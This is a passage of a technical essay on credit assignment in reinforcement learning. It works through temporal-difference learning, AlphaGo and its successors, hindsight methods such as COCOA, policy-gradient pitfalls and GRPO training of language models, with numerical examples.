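*Temporal-difference learning* estimates a position's value from the estimated value of the position that follows it, before the final result is known. If the only reward comes at the end, the value of a position equals the average value of the positions that can come next. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (2001), in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods*, derive the learning rule from this fact in two steps. They replace the average with the one position that actually came next, and they replace its true value with the program's current estimate. The difference between the two estimates is the temporal-difference error:

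δ = V(next position) − V(current position).

After each move, the program shifts its estimate for the current position a small step towards its estimate for the next one, V(next position). At the end of the game, the final result replaces V(next position). Samuel's checkers program did something similar with its delta, and Schraudolph and colleagues describe the method as an adaptation of Samuel's.

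Suppose a game passes through three positions on Black's turn, A, B and C. Black plays the extension at A, misreads the fight at B, makes a last move at C and loses. The program estimates Black's chance of winning as 0.50 at A, 0.60 at B and 0.20 at C.

| Black's move | Estimate before the move | Estimate after the move | δ | Result minus a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension at A | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
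| Misreading at B | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Last move at C | 0.20 | 0 (loss) | −0.20 | −0.50 |

The extension gets a positive δ even though Black lost, and the misreading gets the largest negative δ. The three δ values add up to −0.50, which is the result minus the estimate at A, because the estimates in between cancel.

The loss still affects the extension, but only indirectly. If the program corrects each estimate by a tenth of its error, A rises to 0.51, B falls to 0.56 and C falls to 0.18. The next time Black plays the extension, its δ will be only +0.05. Further games through B will show whether that reduction was right.

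The method saves games because it can reuse one estimate for many moves. Suppose a new opening move always leads to a position that has already come up in 10,000 games through other moves, and the player won 60% of them. The estimate for that position has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the player can judge the new move after trying it once. Without the estimate, she would need about 10,000 games with the new move to judge it as accurately.

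The drawback is bias. If the program wrongly puts B at 0.45, the extension's δ is −0.05, and the program will mark the extension down every time Black plays it until the results of games through B correct the estimate. A program that stores a separate number for each position can eventually make that correction, but the same position rarely comes up twice in Go. A neural network has to estimate a new position from similar ones, and it may stay wrong about some of them. Schraudolph and colleagues note that the simplest form of the rule provably finds the true values only under very particular conditions, and that their program, like many others, used it where those conditions didn't hold.

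### Backgammon and small-board Go

Gerald Tesauro of IBM used temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, on games against itself. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes this as apparently the first use of the method on a complex task. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the network started with random weights and reached a strong intermediate level when given only a plain description of the board. Tesauro estimated that, with added features that people had designed to describe a position, it played almost as well as the world's best players. That version stopped improving after about 1.5 million games.

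Backgammon suits this method because the dice lead the program into varied positions even if it always plays the move it rates highest. Go has no dice, so Schraudolph and colleagues had to add randomness to their program's moves when they copied Tesauro's approach on a small 9×9 board. Their first network predicted the difference between the players' final scores. It needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public program.

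They then redesigned the network to apply the same small set of weights across the whole board, and trained it to predict who would end up owning each point. The final position of a 9×9 game then provided 81 pieces of feedback instead of one. After 3,000 games against itself, one such network narrowly outperformed Wally. The earlier network had needed about 220 times as many games. The experiment does not separate the benefit of the extra feedback from that of the new design. Both networks used temporal-difference learning, so the method alone did not make learning fast.

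The choice of training opponent also affected how well a network learned. A network that trained against a version of Wally weakened by random moves soon overtook the one that trained against itself. After about 2,000 games, both began to specialise in beating their training opponents and got worse against Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. The researchers then switched one network's training opponent to Many Faces, and after another 1,000 games it could reliably beat that program set to a low skill level.

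Schraudolph and colleagues thought their networks played the opening better than the later stages. They took this as a sign that information from the final position was reaching the early moves, and that the middle game had too many different situations for the networks to capture. Samuel's program, by contrast, was weaker in the opening.

### How far to trust the estimates

A program does not have to choose between the final result and the estimate for the next position. *Generalised advantage estimation*, the method that OpenAI Five used, combines them. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, give the standard formula for the estimated advantage of the move at time t:

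Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Here δ(t) is the reward at time t plus γ times the estimate for the next position, minus the estimate for the current one. The discount γ reduces the weight of distant rewards, and we can set it to 1 for a game with a single final result. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the errors after later moves count. The table shows the credit for the extension in the three-position game.

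| λ | Calculation | Credit for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 − 0.36 − 0.16 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.10 − 0.40 − 0.20 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0, the credit depends only on the estimates for A and B. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, and the credit is the final result minus the estimate for A. An error in that estimate adds noise but no bias, because the estimate serves only as a baseline.

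If all the estimates are right, the later errors average zero, so the extension gets the same average credit at every λ, and a lower λ only reduces noise. Suppose all 250 moves in an even game contribute equally to the variance of the result. At λ = 1, an early move's credit includes the full variance from about 250 moves. At λ = 0.95, the squared weights add up to about 10, so the variance is about 1/24 as large and the program needs about 1/24 as many games.

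If the estimates are wrong, a lower λ adds bias. Suppose the network's estimates don't reflect the benefit of the extension until a fight breaks out 100 moves later. At λ = 0.95, the error at that point has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the extension gets almost no credit. Ramesh and colleagues argue that favouring recent moves in this way may be too simple for complex tasks.

### AlphaGo's two networks

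AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used both raw results and learned values. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict the moves in 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of the network with REINFORCE on games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

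The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

REINFORCE can therefore improve play in full-length games of Go from final results alone. But the network had already learned human openings and how to follow them up, so the experiment doesn't show that results alone could have taught it those openings. The improved network was also less useful than the original for choosing which moves AlphaGo's search should examine. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while REINFORCE optimises for the single best one.

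AlphaGo's second network estimated the value of a position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised results instead of learning what makes a position good. A game of 200 moves provides 200 positions, but consecutive positions differ by only one stone and all of them share a single result. A large network can therefore reduce its training error by recognising each game and recalling who won, which doesn't help it evaluate positions from new games.

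"Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search" kept its value network from memorising game results by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the REINFORCE-trained policy network played against itself. Recognising one game no longer helped the value network with any other position in the data.

| Training data | Mean squared error on the training positions | Mean squared error on new positions |
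|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

Human games and self-play games may not be equally hard to predict, so separating the positions may not explain all of the drop in error from 0.37 to 0.234. The gap in error between training and new positions shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, which is clearer evidence that the separation helped.

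This solution used a whole game for each training position, but the trained value network could then judge a position without playing more games. The alternative was to have the REINFORCE-trained policy play many games from the position to the end and average the results. A single estimate from the network was nearly as accurate and took 15,000 times less computation.

### A separate target for every move

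*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. The program used a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position, to set a separate target for each move. It no longer used the result of a game to decide which of its moves to make more likely.

1. A single neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
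2. The search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each simulation follows a line of play, choosing at every step the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. The other is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network favours and smaller for moves that the search has already tried often.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes this evaluation in the average for every move that led there.
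4. The search turns the number of simulations through each move into a probability. In the simplest setting, this is the move's share of the simulations. The program uses these probabilities to choose its move.
5. Training then brings the network's own move probabilities closer to the search's probabilities, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.

The last step minimises the following quantity, which the program calculates for each position:

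(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the probability the search gives to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gives it. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. The result appears only in the first term, so the second term trains the move probabilities the same way whether the program won or lost.

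Suppose the network plays the extension at move 15 with a probability of 40%, and the search raises this to 75%. If each move has its own parameter, as in the softmax example, the push on the extension's parameter is 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35 in every game. With REINFORCE, the average push was only 0.0024, and even with a baseline its standard deviation was about 0.24. With the search, Black's excellent extension is reinforced even in the lost game, because its target does not depend on the blunder at move 181. Other games are no longer needed to cancel a punishment for the loss.

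The result still matters because it trains the value estimates that guide later searches. If the network misjudges a kind of position, the search can repeat the mistake. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them much later in training than Silver and colleagues expected. This may be because a search can miss a long forced sequence if the network gives the moves in it low probabilities.

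The program played 4.9 million games in three days, starting from random moves. At first it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. Later it discovered standard corner openings used by professionals, and eventually it chose previously unknown variations over them. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero played relatively few games but used a lot of computation. A program without search evaluates one position per move, while AlphaGo Zero ran up to 1,600 simulations per move. By that count, its 4.9 million games took about as many evaluations as 7.8 billion games without search. Tree search also requires the exact rules of the game to determine what position each move leads to.

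### Learning Go without search

A program called QZero has since learned Go without search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero's single network to estimate Q, the value of each possible move. In simplified form, the target for a move is the reward it brings minus the next position's estimated value for the opponent. The program chooses moves at random, with higher probabilities for moves with higher estimates.

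QZero can learn from old games, unlike REINFORCE, because an old game still records which position followed each move, and the program can evaluate that position with its current network. QZero stored its latest 150 million moves, enough for 600,000 games of 250 moves, and trained on random samples from them.

Liu and Wang first tried to train QZero's network from random weights using its own estimates, which were meaningless at the start. In all three attempts, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Liu and Wang then began training with the final result as the target for every move and switched to estimated values later. All three of these attempts succeeded. QZero therefore needed to learn from final results before it could learn from more precise estimates.

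QZero trained for five months on seven graphics processors, one of which played the games. Liu and Wang say it is indisputable that learning without search uses data far more efficiently, but they don't give the total number of games QZero played, so we can't check this.

QZero reached 5 dan, an advanced amateur rank, on an online Go platform. Liu and Wang estimate that this corresponds to an Elo rating of 2,000–2,100. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games, and top professionals are rated about 3,600–3,800.

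| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| QZero | 2,000–2,100 | not tested |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat the European champion | about 2,200 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games | 3,055 | 5,185 |

QZero's performance is comparable to AlphaGo's only when AlphaGo plays without its search, although Liu and Wang call the two comparable. QZero's rating is also a rough conversion from its online games against people. QZero was still improving steadily when they tested it.

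QZero also learned from more than wins and losses. Its reward for a win was 5 plus a bonus that grew slowly with the margin, so a win by half a point earned about 5.4 and a win by 99.5 points earned about 9.

### Moving the reward to an earlier step

Unrelated rewards can hide the benefit of an early decision, as the apples did in the maze that Hung and colleagues studied. In a similar task that researchers often use, the player can pick up a key, then spends a long time collecting apples, and finally reaches a door. The player needs the key to open the door and collect the treasure behind it.

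RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, trains a network to predict an episode's total reward from what has happened so far. It then redistributes the reward to the steps at which the prediction changed. Suppose the prediction rises from 2 to 10 when the player picks up the key. That step receives a reward of 8, even if the treasure comes 100 steps later, so the policy no longer has to connect those two distant events.

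Ordinary temporal-difference learning has trouble with such delays because information about the treasure has to travel back through the estimates for all the steps in between. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, cite RUDDER for the finding that correcting the resulting bias can take exponentially many updates. But RUDDER depends on its predictor, and if the prediction rises at the wrong step, that step gets the reward. Meulemans and colleagues also say that such methods use rules of thumb to decide how much reward to move.

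### Working backwards from what happened

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates which earlier moves made a later event more likely. Suppose a policy plays a certain move in 40% of all games, but in 60% of the games that later reach a certain position. By Bayes' rule, the move made that position 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 times as likely as it was on average. If the two percentages are equal, the move did not change the chance of reaching that position. The method multiplies each later reward by this ratio, which it can calculate for every available move, including those the player did not choose.

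The original version uses the position at the time of the reward as the later event. Meulemans and colleagues found a serious weakness in this. If a later position reveals exactly which moves the player made, the model treats those moves as certainly necessary to reach it. Every earlier move then gets credit for every later reward, as in REINFORCE. They tested this on artificial decision trees, varying how often different moves led to the same position. The variance fell as more sequences of moves shared positions, and it was as high as REINFORCE's when every sequence led to a different position. Go is close to that extreme, because most stones stay on the board and reveal much of the game.

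Their own method, COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis), uses the reward itself as the later event, or a learned description of the object that provided it. Each move's coefficient is the ratio minus 1. A move that makes a reward 50% more likely gets +0.5, and one that has no effect on the reward gets zero. The program can therefore ignore the apples when it decides whether to pick up the key.

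The tests of COCOA used a version of the key task with a distance of 100 between the key and the door. When each method had exact coefficients or values, COCOA learned to fetch the key almost immediately, while the position-based hindsight method did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned faster than the other methods when all of them had to learn their models from experience. It did noticeably worse when the treasure was worth the same as some of the apples, because the size of a reward no longer identified its source. The version that used learned descriptions avoided this problem.

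COCOA has two main drawbacks. An inaccurate model adds bias, and the program has to keep retraining the model because the correct ratios change whenever the policy changes.

In a game with only a win or a loss at the end, COCOA has no unrelated rewards to ignore. Black plays the extension in 40% of all games and in 0.4 × 0.51 ÷ 0.504 = 40.5% of won games. The coefficient for a win is therefore 0.012, which is the extension's advantage of 0.006 divided by the position's value of 0.504. A model that learned about this position separately from others would need about as many games to detect the difference between 40% and 40.5% as it would to measure the advantage directly. A neural network might need fewer if it could use what it had learned from similar positions.

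### When COCOA becomes noisy

Ramesh and colleagues found that COCOA can itself have very high variance, even with a perfect model of which actions lead to which rewards. COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards and treats the reward immediately after an action the same way REINFORCE does. If these immediate rewards are random, all of their noise enters the update.

The problem appears in a task where the first of 50 decisions is whether to take an umbrella, and only that decision matters. Every step before the last brings a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, and the last brings +0.02 if the first decision was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. With a perfect model, COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA, a modified version that also applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards.

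A simpler experiment shows the size of the difference. A player chooses between two actions with average rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the player chooses each action half the time, the true average push towards the better action is 0.25. In 1,000 trials, the variance of the push was 5.99 with COCOA and 0.11 with R-HCA. The average push would equal one standard error after about 96 trials with COCOA, but only about two with R-HCA. This comparison leaves out the work of learning the model, and a perfect model of this task would already show which action was better.

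R-HCA still outperformed COCOA in the umbrella task when both had to learn their models. But COCOA's weakness hardly matters in a game with only a final result, because the immediate reward is zero after every move except the last. The two methods therefore differ only in how they treat that move.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared R-HCA with a standard program that used generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.8. In one task, the player had to position a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle froze after a set number of steps. Random rewards arrived throughout the fall. When the paddle froze after four of the 39 steps and the random rewards were large, the standard program failed almost completely, but R-HCA did well. When the random rewards were small, the standard program did better in nearly every version of the task. The standard program also learned faster and scored much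 higher at landing a simulated spacecraft, where useful rewards follow soon after each action.

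## When do more games fail to correct the verdict on a move?

Noise in an estimate shrinks as a learner plays more games, but bias stays the same size. The average squared error after n games is

bias² + (variance of one game) ÷ n.

Suppose a player chooses between two equally good moves by coin toss, and a flaw in her method adds five percentage points to one move's measured win rate. After n games, the noise in the measured gap between the moves is about 1/√n. This is about ten points after 100 games, enough to hide the flaw. After 40,000 games the noise is only half a point, so she becomes confident that one move is better even though they are equal.

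An average can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The beginner's record with the gambit is an example.

### A good move followed by weak play

The beginner finds the gambit's follow-up 20% of the time, so he wins 38% of games with the gambit and 50% with the quiet opening. If he plays each opening in half of his games, the 12-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error after 100 games, but 12 times its standard error after 10,000. More games therefore make him surer that the gambit is bad. It is the worse opening for him while he follows it up this badly, but he would win 70% of his gambit games if he always found the right follow-up.

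A learner's play changes while it collects these results, however. Whenever it plays the gambit, it also gets evidence about the follow-up, which raises its chance of winning by 40 points. Let p be the probability of the gambit and q the probability of the follow-up. With one parameter for each choice, the average pushes are

- p(1 − p)(0.4q − 0.2) on the gambit
- 0.4pq(1 − q) on the follow-up.

If the beginner starts by playing the gambit in half of his games, the push on the gambit is −0.030 and the push on the follow-up is +0.032, so he plays the gambit less often but follows it up better. Once q passes 50%, the push on the gambit becomes positive. The outcome therefore depends on whether he learns the follow-up before the gambit becomes too rare to practise.

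We can calculate how rare it becomes if the learner follows the average update in very small steps. Dividing one push by the other and integrating shows that

ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/(2q(1 − q))

stays constant during training. The gambit is rarest when q reaches 50%, and the last term is then exactly 2. The table gives the results for players who start with the gambit in half of their games.

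| Chance of finding the follow-up at the start | Wins with the gambit at the start | Lowest probability of playing the gambit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 34% |
| 10% | 34% | 7% |
| 5% | 32% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2% | 31% | 1 in 6 billion |

The gambit eventually recovers in every row, but no real training run would last long enough for this to happen in the last row, where the player would practise the follow-up only about once in six billion games. In real training, noise could also make the gambit disappear in the other rows. Larger batches would not help, because even the average update makes the gambit less likely at first.

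The starting policy matters just as much. If a player has a 5% chance of finding the follow-up and initially plays the gambit in 90% of games, that rate will never fall below about two-thirds.

One fix is to start some training games from the position after the gambit. In those games, the average push on the follow-up is 0.4q(1 − q), however rarely the player chooses the gambit himself. A coach might similarly have a beginner practise a position before recommending the opening that leads to it.

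### Policy gradients that stall

The beginner's difficulty is a simple example of a general problem, getting stuck at a poor local optimum. If he never plays the gambit, both pushes are zero, and no small change to his policy improves his results. He wins 50% of games when he could win 70%.

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that a softmax policy with separate parameters for each position eventually reaches the best policy, given exact gradients, small enough steps and training episodes that can start from any position. They could not say how long this would take, but conjectured that the time could grow exponentially.

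Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that it can be at least that bad. They built a chain of positions, each with at most three moves. The rewards make the best move in a position look bad until the policy plays well later in the chain, so the probability of choosing that move keeps falling until the policy has nearly learned the position two places later. The number of updates needed to learn a position is therefore at least about the number needed for that later position, raised to the power of 1.5. If one position takes 1,000 updates, then, ignoring constant factors, the position two places earlier takes at least about 32,000, and the one two places before that takes at least about 5.6 million.

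This example has no noise, so more games per update cannot help. Training also starts from every position with equal probability, so varying the starting positions does not fully fix the problem either.

Changing the update rule works better. The ordinary policy gradient changes a move's parameter in proportion to the move's advantage multiplied by the probability of playing it and by how often the position comes up. The *natural policy gradient* removes the last two factors, so the change is proportional to the advantage alone. The beginner then learns the follow-up at full speed even if he rarely plays the gambit. For the player in the last row of the table, the probability of the gambit would fall only to 22%, instead of 1 in 6 billion.

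Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of updates this method needs does not depend on the number of positions or moves. Li and colleagues suggest that the contrast helps explain why PPO and TRPO, which build on the natural gradient, work well in practice. But both results assume the program knows every advantage exactly. A real program has to estimate the advantage of a rare move from the few games in which it appears.

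### A move that the policy never tries

If a policy gives a move zero probability, playing more games will never give that move credit. Agarwal and colleagues likewise point out that a whole policy has zero gradient if it never reaches a rewarded position, even if the policy is very bad.

Trying the right move occasionally may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues analysed another chain, with four moves in each position, only one of which leads towards the reward. For a chain of about 1,000 positions, they proved that if the policy plays the right move less than a quarter of the time in every position, the length of the gradient is below 10^−119. A program that estimated this gradient by playing would get zero. The learning rule is at fault rather than the task, because programs that systematically seek out what they have not yet tried can learn such a chain in a manageable number of steps.

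A common repair is to reward the policy for keeping its choices varied. Agarwal and colleagues studied a strong version, which adds a penalty that becomes infinite as any move's probability approaches zero. This adds a push on each move in proportion to

1/(number of moves) − π(a|s),

which is positive for any move that the policy plays less often than it would by choosing evenly. The push does not depend on results, so it brings back moves that have almost disappeared. With it, the time needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the episode, as long as training also starts from sufficiently varied positions. The penalty has a cost, because the policy must keep playing some bad moves, so its weight has to be small.

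Go programs that use search have to explore within the search as well. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a program that learned from 4.2 million games against itself in its main training run. In that run, KataGo searched thoroughly on about a quarter of its turns, chosen at random, and quickly on the rest. In the thorough searches, it adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search will sometimes consider unexpected moves. Wu noticed that even when such a move was good, its first evaluation might be poor, and the search would then drop it. KataGo therefore guarantees each move that the search has tried at least

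√(2 × the move's probability × the number of simulations so far)

simulations. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least three or four out of 600. Most of these moves really are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra simulations from its training targets unless the search finds that the move deserved them.

Self-play can still miss whole kinds of positions, because a program never has to defend against an attack that its copy never tries. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks by programs trained to beat KataGo, whose latest networks had by then trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. More self-play would probably not have removed these weaknesses. Adding the attackers' games to the training data is a more direct remedy, at least for the attacks in those games.

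### Openings that strong players prefer

A program that learns from recorded human games cannot choose which moves the players try. Suppose a database contains 1,000 games by strong players and 1,000 by weaker ones, all against similar opponents. Opening B is four percentage points better than opening A for both groups, but A is popular among strong players.

| | Wins with A | Wins with B |
|---|---|---|
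| Strong players | 512 of 800 (64%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |
| Weaker players | 72 of 200 (36%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All recorded games | 584 of 1,000 (58.4%) | 456 of 1,000 (45.6%) |
| Expected if a coin toss chose the opening | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

In the full database, A looks almost 13 points better because it was mostly played by strong players. Two million games with the same pattern would show the same gap with much less noise.

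Choosing the opening by coin toss would fix this, as it would for the player who was sometimes tired, but we can't do that for games people have already played. For those games, we can compare the openings within each group and then weight the groups equally. This gives (64 + 36)/2 = 50% for A and (68 + 40)/2 = 54% for B, as in the coin-toss experiment.

But adjusting works only for differences the database records. If the best players within the strong group also prefer A, some of the error will remain. And if strong players never play B, the records cannot show how well they would do with it.

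### Opponents that change

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so old results show how a move did against a weaker opponent. Suppose a trap won 60% of games until the opponent learned to avoid it, and now wins 40%. A learner that averages 90,000 old games with 10,000 new ones will estimate the trap's win rate at 58%, which is 18 points too high even though the standard error is only 0.16 points.

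The usual fix is to discard old games. KataGo trained on a moving window of recent positions, which grew from 250,000 to about 22 million, about a tenth of all the positions generated by the end of the run. A short window reduces bias but leaves more noise, so the best length depends on how fast the policy is changing. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained a 9×9 Go program on games from the last 4 to 20 versions of its network, using fewer versions when the network was changing quickly to keep the data consistent.

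Training on recent games doesn't guarantee progress either. In *SAI*, an earlier paper on the same program, Morandin, Amato and colleagues trained networks on a 7×7 board. In run after run, a new network soundly beat the previous best, even after the style of play had stopped developing. When the researchers matched networks from different stages, they found cycles of three or more in which each network regularly beat the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. A learner in such a cycle can keep finding the best reply to its current opponent indefinitely without becoming stronger overall.

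Morandin and colleagues thought the problem was mainly peculiar to the 7×7 board, since tests of Leela Zero, an open-source program for full-size Go, had shown real improvement. To measure strength, they played each new network against a fixed panel of 15 others. Training against a mixture of earlier opponents, as AlphaGo did, applies the same idea to learning.

### Results that count for too little

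Hung and colleagues describe discounting as a bias introduced deliberately to reduce noise. With a discount factor of γ per step, a program learns to plan only a small multiple of 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

| Steps until the result | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a program would give up a certain win worth 1 that is 1,000 steps away for an immediate reward of 0.0001, and more games would only confirm that choice.

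If the only reward is for winning and all games are equally long, discounting doesn't change which early move has the higher value, but it makes the updates to early moves much weaker than those to late ones. If game lengths differ, discounting can reverse which move has the higher value. Suppose a reckless attack wins 30% of games after 100 more moves, and patient play wins 90% after 250. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the attack is worth 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.11 and patient play only 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.07. At γ = 0.999, the attack is worth 0.27 and patient play 0.70.

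The obvious fix is to move γ closer to 1, or to set it to exactly 1 in a game with a single final result. In tasks with many other rewards, this brings back the noise that discounting removed. Hung and colleagues proposed *Temporal Value Transport*, which keeps the discount and still credits distant decisions. Their program stores memories of what it has seen and uses them to predict later rewards. When it recalls an early moment, the method gives the actions at that moment credit for the later reward, skipping the steps in between. They acknowledge that the method relies partly on rules of thumb.

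An easier version of the maze task shows that discounting doesn't prevent the program from remembering. The program saw the coloured square without searching for it and only had to remember it while collecting apples. It learned to do this with γ = 0.96, which gives a reward 25 steps away only about a third of its weight. At step 526 of one episode, it was reading memories it had stored in the first few steps. It needed a γ much closer to 1 only when it had to search for the square, because the search was an early action that was rewarded much later.

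### Winning by half a point

Training only on wins and losses does not reward a program for winning by a larger margin. When AlphaGo and similar programs are far ahead, they often play moves that give up points. These moves are mistakes only if we want more than a win, such as the best move for a student to copy.

Morandin and colleagues model the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the expected lead:

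chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−β × lead)),

where β is larger when the final score is more certain. Take β = 1 and a slack move that costs two points. In a close game, it might turn a lead of one point into a deficit of one, and the chance of winning would fall from 73% to 27%. About four games would be enough for that gap to equal one standard error. For a player who is ten points ahead, the same slack move lowers the chance from 99.995% to 99.97%, and the number rises to about 9,000. If both moves always win, no number of games will separate them.

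The same happens to a player who is certain to lose. On the 7×7 board, White received 9.5 extra points, enough to win with perfect play. Once a network played almost perfectly as White, its play as Black typically got worse at random as training continued.

Rewarding the margin itself, which seems the natural fix, worked badly in the most direct test. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board to predict and maximise the score difference. After 1.4 million self-play games, it had stopped improving, about 1,500 Elo points below a comparable program trained on wins. At that difference, it would win about one game in 5,600.

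A strong amateur beat the score-trained program 14–1, although the program had held a clear advantage in several of the games it lost. It would not sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere. In balanced positions, it repeatedly attacked to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost. We would expect this from a program that rates a small chance of a huge win above a large chance of a small one. The experiment was a single training run on a small board, so it doesn't show that score training always fails.

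In other games, the score can be a better reward than the win or loss. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared the two in Carcassonne, a board game in which players score points by placing tiles. Two otherwise similar search programs played 50 games in each seating order. The one that used the score difference won 48–2 in one order and 45–4 with one draw in the other. Neither program was learning from these games. Each used its reward to evaluate 400 simulations, and a score may give a short search more information than a win or a loss does.

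*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) tested two kinds of reward for a program playing a video game about building and commanding armies. Rewarding it only for wins and losses worked well against easy opponents but relatively poorly against a difficult one. Rewarding it for the game's built-in score also had problems. The score did not always rise with the win rate, and the program could miss its best chance to attack the enemy base by pursuing it.

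Several Go programs use the score without making it the main goal. Morandin and colleagues' program evaluates moves as if the leader had fewer points, which makes the game close again. With a ten-point handicap for the player who is ten points ahead, the slack move lowers the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 12%, a difference the program can easily detect. To learn how such handicaps affect the result, the program played extra training games from uneven positions, with bonus points that made them even. The researchers tested it in five 7×7 positions with more than one winning move. In three of them, larger handicaps made the networks choose the highest-scoring move more often. In the other two, the networks already chose that move more than 90% of the time.

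KataGo maximises a combination of its chance of winning and a function of the score. It also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. Wu explains that when the network loses because it misjudged one region, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. Errors in the ownership predictions identify that region, and training on ownership made learning more efficient even after the program had reached roughly professional strength.

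## Does the argument hold for language models that write long answers?

A language model can learn to solve maths problems much as a program learns Go from wins and losses. The model writes an answer, a program marks it right or wrong, and that mark is the outcome reward. Each answer is an episode, and each token in it is a move. The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests.

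These episodes can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts answers to grade-school maths problems at about 500 tokens and answers to hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained on right-or-wrong marks, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on one 2025 competition, which is about 90 times the number of moves in a 250-move game of Go.

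### Eight answers to one problem

A common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), judges each answer against other answers to the same problem.

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, choosing each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. The checking program gives each answer a mark, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the standard deviation of the group's marks. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give this formula.
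4. It multiplies the score of every token in the answer by the resulting number, as REINFORCE does with the result of a game.

If the model writes eight answers and gets two right, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.

| | Mark | Mark minus average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 right answers | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 wrong answers | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

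Every token in a right answer gets +1.73, including any false starts, and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58, including any good ideas.

A baseline should not depend on the moves it helps to judge, but this average includes the answer's own mark. This is harmless because it only makes the update a little smaller. A related method, RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the other seven, which gives a right answer 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. These are the numbers in the third column multiplied by 8/7.

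Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A lone right answer in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each right answer gets +1 if four of the eight are right. Without the division, these values would be +0.88 and +0.50. GRPO therefore does not exactly follow the gradient of the average mark.

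If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average, so every token gets zero and the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

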